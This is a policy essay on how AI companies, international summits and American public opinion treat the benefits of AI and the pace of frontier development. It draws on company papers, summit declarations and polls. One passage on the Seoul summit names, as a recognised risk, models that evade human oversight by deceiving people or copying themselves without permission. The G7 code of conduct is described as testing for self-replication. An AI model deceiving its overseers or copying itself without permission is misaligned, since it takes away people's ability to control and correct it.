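OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dated 2 June 2026, directly addressed the question of pace. It was aimed at Washington, and the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that it appeared the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the week that Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI began with the benefits for scientific discovery, economic opportunity and national security, then turned to the dangers with "At the same time". It argued that democratic governments should decide how fast AI advances, and that no single laboratory,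 company or interest group should do so.

Two days later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of the company's research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They proposed that leading companies work out how to do it together and how to verify that rivals had stopped, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

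OpenAI's position has a good argument behind it, since a company that set the pace for everyone would hold the kind of unaccountable power that critics of the industry fear. But until a government decides, each company continues at the speed it has chosen, and OpenAI's proposals would give American officials little control over that speed. Federal evaluators would have to test the most capable models before public release, once they had the staff and equipment. They could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic's plan would let officials stop a release, but not the training that comes before it.

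On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki went further and hoped that an international organisation would one day be able to coordinate action against catastrophic risk, including "slowing frontier development when needed". In the same document, they commit OpenAI to automating its own research. They could derive both aims from OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Someone who stresses the benefits can read the mission as a reason to hurry, while someone who stresses "ensure" or "all" can read it as a reason for care. OpenAI (2026) also lists universal prosperity among the principles behind its policy work, and that principle is just as open to both readings.

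OpenAI's June papers therefore did more to promote oversight than to slow development. The company's research kept accelerating over the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that when Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown that September, OpenAI's AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked.

### What researchers have counted

A few studies examine company language more systematically. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, together with 30 research publications. They grouped related words, so that "safe" and "safety" count as one term, and tracked each term by year. The website articles gave these totals:

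| Term | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Benefit humanity | 4 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Wilfley and colleagues were studying ethical language, and only one of their nine main terms, "benefit humanity", describes what AI is good for. An article about a better cancer test would add nothing to that term's count, so the 2024 figures do not show that OpenAI wrote 38 times as much about safety as about benefits. The totals also don't adjust for how much OpenAI published each year, and mentions of safety and of benefit both jumped in 2023, so the counts do not show one replacing the other. Counting words without their context can also mislead. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017 and only 27 times in 2019, probably because the word is also a technical term for the rule an AI system uses to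 choose its actions.

Pérez-Urbina examined fewer texts more closely, starting with 32 essays, articles and book chapters of at least 750 words and selecting two each by the seven executives and investors who had written most on the subject. Ten of the 14 combined a near-utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Pérez-Urbina also scored each text by subtracting the number of critical statements from the number of enthusiastic ones. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* was strongly enthusiastic. Amodei's tone evidently varied with the occasion. His 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were strongly critical, while Pérez-Urbina labelled *Machines of Loving Grace* "benign techno-optimism" because it mixed high hopes with doubts.

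These scores measure faith in technology, not support for faster AI development. Proposing a technical solution to a danger counts as enthusiasm and acknowledging the danger counts as criticism, but the proposal gets twice the weight. An executive who acknowledged that AI might escape control and asked for more alignment research could therefore score as an enthusiast, even while asking everyone to slow down.

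Barkett's comparison covers only the two essays from 2024. Barkett concludes that the arguments come at least partly from the companies' position, because the leaders of rival companies made the same arguments despite their different temperaments. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may also have played a part, and two essays are not enough to separate these causes. A better test would compare them with similar essays by scientists who don't run AI companies. Neither Barkett nor Pérez-Urbina measured how readers responded to this writing.

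### Belief and business

One explanation for promises of enormous benefits is commercial, since they support a company's share price and make regulation look harmful. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the sale could value Anthropic at nearly a trillion dollars. The other explanation is that the executives believe what they write. People who expect AI to cure most diseases are more likely than others to start companies that build it, and then to write essays like these.

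Barkett considers the commercial reading true but incomplete. An executive who writes as a steward of humanity's future may come to see the company's interests as part of that stewardship. If so, stricter rules on corporate publicity would not change much. This explanation is plausible but would be very hard to test from published essays.

Most of what the companies have done fits both explanations. When Anthropic asks for mandatory testing, it may be worried about its models, or it may expect smaller competitors to find the tests harder to afford. Better evidence would come from cases where a company had to choose between the promised benefits and revenue. A company that cared most about cures would give scarce chips to research on diseases of the poor even when paying customers wanted them, and would publish results that its rivals could use. It would also accept safety checks that delayed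 its own products more than anyone else's. Internal messages about such decisions would reveal more about its motives than any public letter.

Researchers could also compare what a company tells different audiences. Companies listed on the American stock market have to describe their risks in annual reports. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed 444 sentences about AI risk from such reports, including those of the ten largest American technology firms. Researchers could compare sentences like these with the same firm's public essays from the same year. If the firm tells investors about a serious danger that it plays down in the essays, or the reverse, the difference would be some evidence of whom each text was meant to persuade.

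OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 made one such test easier. It left a non-profit to oversee the business, which has to report each year on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, saw early signs that the non-profit was not providing the intended oversight, but acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public. A record of the non-profit delaying a profitable release would be good evidence that the mission constrains the company.

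Even proof that these promises are sincere would not settle how they affect the pace of development, because a sincere mission can increase enmity between rivals. Zuckerberg wrote that others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole". If he believes this, a competitor's superintelligence is worth much less to him than Meta's own, even if it works safely, whereas a company that only wanted to sell software might be content with second place. In the race model, a leader whose rivals all think as he does has to take more risks to stay ahead.

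## How international summits moved from safety to opportunity

Governments held four international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026 and negotiated a closing text for each. None of these texts is binding or limits how fast a company may train new models, but they record what governments were willing to say together about AI's dangers. Governments warned of catastrophe in the first text and did not use the word "risk" in the fourth.

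### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in agreeing to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and its potential to improve "human wellbeing, peace and prosperity", though people remember it for its warnings. The signatories wrote that people should develop and use AI safely to realise that potential. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, and were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

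The signatories also addressed the interests of governments that cared more about growth. They agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. On oversight, they promised to study frontier risks together, make risk-based policies at home and meet again the next year.

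Bletchley's more lasting result was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) counts Britain's institute as the summit's practical achievement. It grew out of a taskforce to which the British government had given £100 million earlier in 2023, and the United States launched its own institute the same month as the summit, according to Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). Both institutes were set up to test models and improve testing methods, but neither could order a company to withhold a model.

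South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Pérez-Urbina treats the addition of innovation as an early sign that the consensus was changing. This is weak evidence, because the Bletchley signatories had already written about innovation and growth, and the governments in Seoul went into more detail about risk than Bletchley's had.

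Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second, longer text the next day. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The leaders also wanted the new safety institutes to form an international network. China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the Seoul Declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. China did not sign the ministers' text either.

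Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, made separate promises, announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government, 2024). Each said it would publish a safety framework explaining how it measured the risks of its frontier models and which risks it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

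This is the only commitment from the four summits that could directly stop frontier development. However, each company sets its own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and no outside body decides whether it has crossed one. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety for the summits, welcomed the promises but said governments would have to add other regulatory measures. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, defended the promises as a way to gain AI's benefits, saying its true potential "will only be unleashed if we're able to grip the risks".

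### Opportunity in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron called the French meeting of February 2025 the AI Action Summit. Its closing statement was mainly about widening access to AI and making it trustworthy and sustainable. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* noted that this was the first summit to discuss AI's energy use. The signatories set no thresholds for severe risk, although ministers in Seoul had planned to have proposals ready by then.

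About 60 governments, including China's, signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the legal magazine Law Gazette. The British government wanted a stronger text. The minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote to a fellow member of the House of Lords that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that he found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The American government gave no official reason. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, many people suspected that the administration disliked the statement's language about diversity and inclusivity.

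Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," which had been the summit's original subject. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He expected AI to bring innovation, jobs, better health care and stronger national security, and said that restricting its development now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies for generations. He argued that restrictions would also unfairly help the companies already in the lead, and gave the example of the EU's data protection law, which he said burdens small firms with endless compliance costs.

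The point about small firms is a reasonable objection to badly designed rules. It is weaker against rules for frontier models, which cost so much to train that few small firms build them. Vance did not explain why the dangers the United States had acknowledged at Bletchley no longer mattered. He presented caution mainly as harmful, but did not estimate how much harm it would do.

Vance also presented the benefits of AI as something countries compete for. The AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He said the United States was the leader and planned to remain so. He invited other countries to become its partners and warned that relying on cheap technology from an authoritarian government meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", the German broadcaster DW reported.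 Every country could share gains such as jobs and better health care, but Vance was also telling other countries to choose a side.

Supporters thought Vance's speech had permanently changed the subject. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised it as a rejection of "risk-averse" European regulation. DW reported that Macron also wanted to cut red tape but argued that people would not trust AI without regulation. Both leaders wanted Europeans to use more AI, but they disagreed about whether rules would help or hinder that.

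### Prosperity at the G7

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, went further when they met in Canada in June 2025. By Kraus's count, the word "safety" never appears in their Statement on AI for Prosperity. "Safe" appears once, in the name of a plan from the year before. "Risks" also appears once, where the G7 (2025) leaders refer to developing countries' fears of "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", so the only risks they name include getting too little AI.

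Most of the statement is about adoption. The leaders promised to bring AI into public services, help small firms use it, find the electricity for it and widen access in developing countries. None of this requires a more capable model, so the statement is weak evidence that governments wanted faster frontier development, though it does show that they wanted to say little jointly about the dangers at the time.

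Two years earlier the G7 had set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The code asks them to test for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. In 2025 the leaders kept the system for companies to report how they follow the code, but promised only to "raise awareness" of it, in a passage about helping small firms and their customers trust AI.

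Kraus looks further back and finds that the G7 has returned to its earlier enthusiasm. Its ministers were enthusiastic about AI between 2016 and 2018, with some attention to risks, and became much more cautious after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Officials may therefore have been cautious in 2023 and 2024 because the technology surprised them, and become less so as they got used to it.

### A text for everyone in New Delhi

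India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers of the closing text. The countries include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The endorsers agreed that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

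The text contains neither "safety" nor "risk". Its closest statement is that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", followed by support for voluntary measures led by industry. All the projects it mentions are voluntary. The closest to oversight is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may choose to use. DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found no commitments on enforceable safety standards and no concrete way to deal with known harms such as biased systems or the misuse of surveillance. It added that the organisers had not designed earlier summits to produce binding standards either.

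Only two of the four summit texts, those from Bletchley and New Delhi, have the support of both the United States and China. The main text of the Bletchley Declaration uses "safety" 12 times and "risk" or "risks" 18 times. The New Delhi text uses none of these words, while mentions of "benefit" or "benefits" rise only from two to four. The Bletchley text is somewhat longer, but that cannot explain a fall to zero. Governments had talked about the benefits from the start, and the larger change is that they stopped talking about the dangers alongside them.

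Officials had settled most of the declaration's text before the leaders arrived. A draft dated 10 February, which the Council of the EU circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is nearly identical to the final version. The Indian government then delayed the release by a day to collect more signatures, according to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026). Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and the next day his country endorsed the declaration. These positions are compatible because the declaration creates no means of governing anyone. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concluded that Washington may support international cooperation as long as it is voluntary.

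Companies also made new promises. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which concern evidence about how people use AI and how it affects jobs. Labour ministries could use this evidence, but no company promised to hold back a model, which the 16 companies in Seoul had done. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the summit's commitments "not completely inconsequential" and thought the most important thing was that any existed.

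### Why benefits gained ground

A government that invites investors to its AI summit has an obvious reason to keep talk of catastrophe out of the closing statement. French organisers hoped the Paris summit would attract investment and make Europe a credible competitor to the United States and China, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Macron used the slogan "plug, baby, plug" to advertise French nuclear power to companies looking for electricity. The summit ended with investments of more than 100 billion, Kraus reports, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the boost to India at $200 billion.

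France's record also shows that the change began before Donald Trump returned to office. In late 2023, around the time it signed at Bletchley, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Only 18 months earlier, it had proposed extending the Act to cover them. Between those two dates, the French company Mistral raised €105 million to build such models. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister and a founding member of Macron's party, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral". Kraus thinks that lobbying of this kind, much of it by far richer companies, helped to turn governments away from focusing on risk. The French government was willing to warn of catastrophic harm while resisting binding rules at home, so the strong language at Bletchley was not a reliable guide to policy even at the time.

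Countries without a frontier company had a different reason to focus on AI's benefits. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) compares AI policies across Africa and finds that nearly all of them emphasize development, while their emphasis on safety varies much more. South Africa, Kenya and Morocco give relatively more attention to governance, while Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal concentrate on adoption and economic opportunity. The dangers these governments discuss are mostly immediate, such as disinformation, loss of privacy, biased algorithms and lost jobs. Kenya's strategy also lists "data colonialism" and the power of the big platforms.

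For a health minister in a poor country, a promise of cheaper computing power matters more than a safety threshold for models that only American and Chinese companies can build. The minister still has reason to care about danger, since a catastrophe caused by frontier AI would also hurt poor countries, but they have little say over whether one happens. Fortune reported that many people came to New Delhi hoping to help middle powers shape AI and to keep a handful of American and Chinese companies from capturing its benefits.

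The United States could meet some of this demand on its own terms. Brookings reported that US officials at New Delhi promoted American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" AI. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to strengthen AI supply chains, according to the regulatory news service MLex. An administration that opposes regulation and wants to sell technology abroad can easily praise shared benefits, because wider use of AI may bring American companies more customers.

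American opposition also gave other governments a reason to avoid strong language on risk. Kraus describes the Trump administration's threat of tariffs against countries whose digital rules harm American companies, and suggests that leaders who wanted to calm diplomatic tensions were less likely to press for AI policies the administration disliked. This is plausible, but Kraus infers it from the order of events, not from anyone's account of the negotiations. The wording of the New Delhi text is consistent with it. Besides "safety" and "risk", the text avoids "diversity" and "inclusive", which many suspected had put the Americans off in Paris.

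Risk is also harder to agree on. The ministers in Seoul took it to mean bioweapons and AI systems that escape human control. Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz, who complained of "so-called 'safety' standards", think the word can be a cover for left-wing social policy. Any government can endorse growth, better hospitals and cheaper computing without giving anything up, but one that signs a statement about risk may later have to restrict its own companies or admit inspectors. A host that measures success by the number of signatures therefore has a reason to cut the paragraphs on risk.

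### Whether benefits pushed safety aside

Many people who work on AI safety believe that the summits did move from safety to opportunity. According to RUSI's article, they came to Paris expecting priorities to change, but also expecting governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a study written before the Paris summit, had recommended that the summits keep the governance of advanced AI as their core focus, or at least as one core track. The closing text from New Delhi showed no such track.

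The best evidence for this view is the unfinished work on thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* had called this work an important first step towards global standards for specific AI risks. Shared thresholds would have given outsiders a way to judge whether companies kept their promise to stop. Without them, each company still judges its own compliance. But the thresholds would also have been voluntary, and it is impossible to know whether governments would have agreed on them if the Paris summit had kept "safety" in its title.

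National institutes changed along with the summits. After the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Some months later, the American government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the additional task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This added defending American companies abroad to the institute's original job of examining their models.

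NATO's plan for adopting new technology, which the alliance summarised in 2025, comes close to excusing racing. In it, NATO refers to the need to "win the technology adoption race" and accepts that "some acquisition and procedural risks" are part of moving quickly. The plan concerns how armies buy technology and resembles what the American defence secretary ordered. No comparable document exists for frontier developers. They were already spending heavily and competing hard while governments were still issuing warnings, so a change in summit language cannot explain why they started.

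The summits' shift from safety to opportunity may have removed a reason for AI companies to slow down. A company that might slow down if its rivals did needs some hope that governments will hold everyone to the same rules, and Vance's speech in Paris made that less likely. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the safety frameworks that the 16 companies published before and after the Paris summit. If several companies loosened their thresholds in the following months and cited the new political mood, that would be much better evidence of an effect than the wording of a communiqué.

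### Whether benefits kept countries at the table

The more favourable reading is that governments traded strong words for wide participation, while the technical work carried on elsewhere. The record of who signed gives it some support:

| Text | Countries | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul (leaders), 2024 | 10 | yes | yes | no |
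| Paris, 2025 | about 60 | no | no | yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 | yes | yes | yes |

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the New Delhi list. The number of African countries rose from three to twelve. The list also includes the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris.

These figures are less impressive than they look, partly because India invited far more countries than Britain had. China signed the most alarming of the four texts, which is evidence against the idea that only mild language could keep it involved. Wide participation matters for some purposes, such as deciding where companies may build data centres or giving an agreement legitimacy. But a handful of companies in two countries do most frontier development, and what those two governments agree matters more for its speed than how many countries sign.

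The evidence for continuity is stronger in technical work. Over 90 experts contributed to the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grew out of the Bletchley process, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) was published in time for the New Delhi summit. Kraus lists other work that continued after the summits shifted towards opportunity, including joint testing by several of the safety institutes and a first dialogue on AI between Britain and China, although he regards such efforts as increasingly the exception. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel, which issued a preliminary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts on 1 July 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cites that report and calls for more international coordination on frontier risks.

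Ministers have used AI's promised benefits to defend safety research. In the foreword to the first safety report, the British and French governments wrote, "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety". A year later Britain's AI minister wrote that a shared understanding of AI's capabilities would "build trust, enable adoption" and lead to prosperity for all. That argument is useful to an official seeking money for safety research in a government that wants growth. But if the purpose of the research is to get people to use AI, the ministers who funded it will not welcome a finding that nobody should build a certain kind of model.

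The research also cannot replace agreements between governments on how to respond to dangerous models, which the summits stopped producing. Scientists can tell a government that a model might help someone make a pathogen, but only the government can decide what a company must do about it. In Seoul, ministers had begun to use the thresholds to connect the science to such decisions. By New Delhi, the reports were longer and better informed, but the governments receiving them had not agreed on any response to a bad result.

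### Guardrails between Washington and Beijing

The dangers of AI returned to the agenda in the autumn of 2026, in talks between the United States and China. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

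Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Presidents Biden and Xi had set a precedent by agreeing to limit AI's part in decisions about nuclear weapons.

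The stated reasons for these talks were risks. An incident channel is for accidents, and guardrails and human control address the fear of losing control of a weapon or an AI system. Neither president needed to mention cures or growth to justify the talks, whereas in New Delhi both governments had signed a text that listed many benefits and no dangers. A danger that threatens both sides gives each a selfish reason to talk, even when they distrust each other and each wants to lead in AI.

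Without a detailed public text, it is hard to say how much the participants in the Shenzhen talks agreed on. The New Delhi declaration was published in full but imposes no obligations, whereas the Shenzhen talks may have produced a real constraint that outsiders cannot check. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would not by itself slow the training of new models. Joint guardrails might slow it if they covered what companies build as well as how armies use it, but Trump gave no details.

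## What the public believes about benefits and about slowing down

The industry view that AI needs "better marketing", which Amodei rejected in June 2026, assumes that people who expect more good from AI will want less regulation of it. American polls partly support that assumption. Optimists about AI are less keen on regulation than pessimists are, but hardly any of them think there is already too much, and many want more.

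### What optimists think of regulation

For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American citizens between 17 February and 20 March. It asked what impact AI would have on the country over ten years, and whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate it. Among people who expected a very negative impact, 83 per cent answered "too little", compared with 57 per cent of those who expected equal good and harm and 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive impact.

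Another 53 per cent of the most optimistic group thought the amount of regulation was about right, which leaves at most about 4 per cent who thought there was too much. But only 7 per cent of the sample, roughly 90 people, were this optimistic, so the 43 per cent figure could easily be off by ten points.

Most people already expect AI to help medicine. In the same survey, 57 per cent thought it would be good for medical research, but only 19 per cent thought it would be good for the economy and 17 per cent for the country as a whole. Sixty-five per cent wanted more regulation, so at least 22 per cent must have wanted it while also expecting AI to be good for medical research. CBS News (2026) asked adults in May what AI companies were trying to achieve. Seventy-one per cent said scientific and medical advances and 78 per cent said more power for themselves, so at least 49 per cent must have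 believed both. Promising these people cures tells them little they don't already believe and gives them no new reason to trust the companies.

Gallup asked Americans about the trade-off between AI rules and the speed of development, in a poll that Public Citizen (2026) dates to September 2025. It ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent wanted development as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

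In the group that wanted to keep the rules, 30 per cent trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56 per cent of those who wanted top speed. This makes trust look decisive, but the second group is very small. Overall, 31 per cent of adults trusted AI, so the share of trusting people who wanted to keep the rules was

(0.80 × 0.30)/0.31 ≈ 77 per cent

The same calculation for everyone else gives 81 per cent, so people who trusted AI to be fair were almost as likely as the rest to want the rules kept. Trusting AI to be fair is not quite the same as expecting benefits from it.

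### Polls after the September calls

On 18 September 2026, days after the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances but pessimistic overall.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,202 adults conducted between 24 and 27 September. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. In a separate question, 86 per cent favoured making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

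Only 34 per cent of the same sample expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Even if the other 66 per cent all supported the standards, total support of 86 per cent means that at least 20 per cent of the sample were optimists who also supported them. So at least 59 per cent of the optimists supported standards that might slow AI down.

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping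 AI under human control, while about half wanted it to give high priority to promoting innovation.

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast before the companies issued their warnings. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts the share at 63 per cent of 5,119 adults in February, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) cites 71 per cent in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. These polls cannot show a trend, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a side. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share choosing "too quickly" was 75 per cent in Pew's February survey and 65 per cent in AP-NORC's September poll.

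Quinnipiac offers a better comparison because it asked the same question twice. In March, 55 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 per cent did. The warnings and the summer's security breaches seem to have barely changed that expectation.

### How opinion has moved since 2023

Americans were more hopeful in the spring of 2023. On 14 April, soon after an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI models, the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated that 48 per cent expected more good than harm from AI and 31 per cent expected more harm than good. Yet 51 per cent supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, while 25 per cent opposed one.

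Those totals mean that many hopeful people did not oppose a pause. Even if every opponent was an optimist, 23 of the 48 points would be people who supported a pause, were neutral or didn't know. The totals don't prove that anyone was both hopeful and in favour of a pause, because 48 and 51 add up to less than 100. Elsey and Moss also found that people who clearly expected more good were especially likely to oppose a pause, and more likely than others to reject a federal regulator for AI.

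Quinnipiac's figures from September 2026 show the reverse, with 34 per cent expecting more good than harm and 53 per cent expecting more harm than good. Some of that change may come from differences in the questions, since Quinnipiac asked about daily life and Rethink Priorities asked about AI in general. In early 2023 a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9 per cent of respondents expected more good than harm.

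Questions repeated over time are safer evidence, and they also show attitudes to AI worsening. The share of people who expected more harm from AI rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Over the same period, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 per cent (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Gallup (2026), however, found that attitudes had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults.

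Some supporters of the industry had expected people to worry less about AI as they used it. In May 2024 Daniel Castro, who directs a research centre at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a pro-industry think tank, complained that the media often vilified AI. He looked forward to people using it, seeing its benefits and realising that their worst fears had not come true (ITIF (2024)). Since then the share of American adults who use chatbots has risen from a third to about a half, according to Pew. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but 48 per cent of them expect it to harm society, compared with 37 per cent of people aged 50 and over.

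### How the choices on offer change the answer

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight questions. AIPI's report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), calls these questions framings, but they described different policies, so the range may reflect the policies as well as the wording. Support was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models and highest for mandatory safety standards as an alternative to no regulation.

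The institute describes its research as independent, but it presents the results as a case for binding rules, and some of its questions are worded in a way that favours such rules. The 78 per cent chose standards that would keep AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The alternative only made users responsible for anything illegal, so it is not surprising that just 8 per cent chose it.

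AIPI's most useful result is that support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative. When the only alternative was a data centre with no rules for its AI, 57 per cent of voters wanted to ban data centres from their area. When the alternative came with safety rules and job protections, support for an identically worded ban fell to 38 per cent. Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI depended even more on the alternative. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66 to 21.

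When a poll finds majority support for pausing AI development, most of those supporters may be willing to accept a slowdown instead. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants superintelligence banned, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have endorsed both. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters in a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress backed a bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator had set rules. But when Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate option, only 30 per cent chose stopping.

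Pollsters have also described the case for speed in different ways. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll that mentioned staying ahead of China, while Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) set the risks of AI against innovation:

| Poll | Cautious option | Faster option | Cautious | Faster |
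|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, May 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if China takes the lead | Stay at the frontier | 35% | 43% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% | 20% |
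| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Regulate strictly because of risks | Regulate minimally to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |

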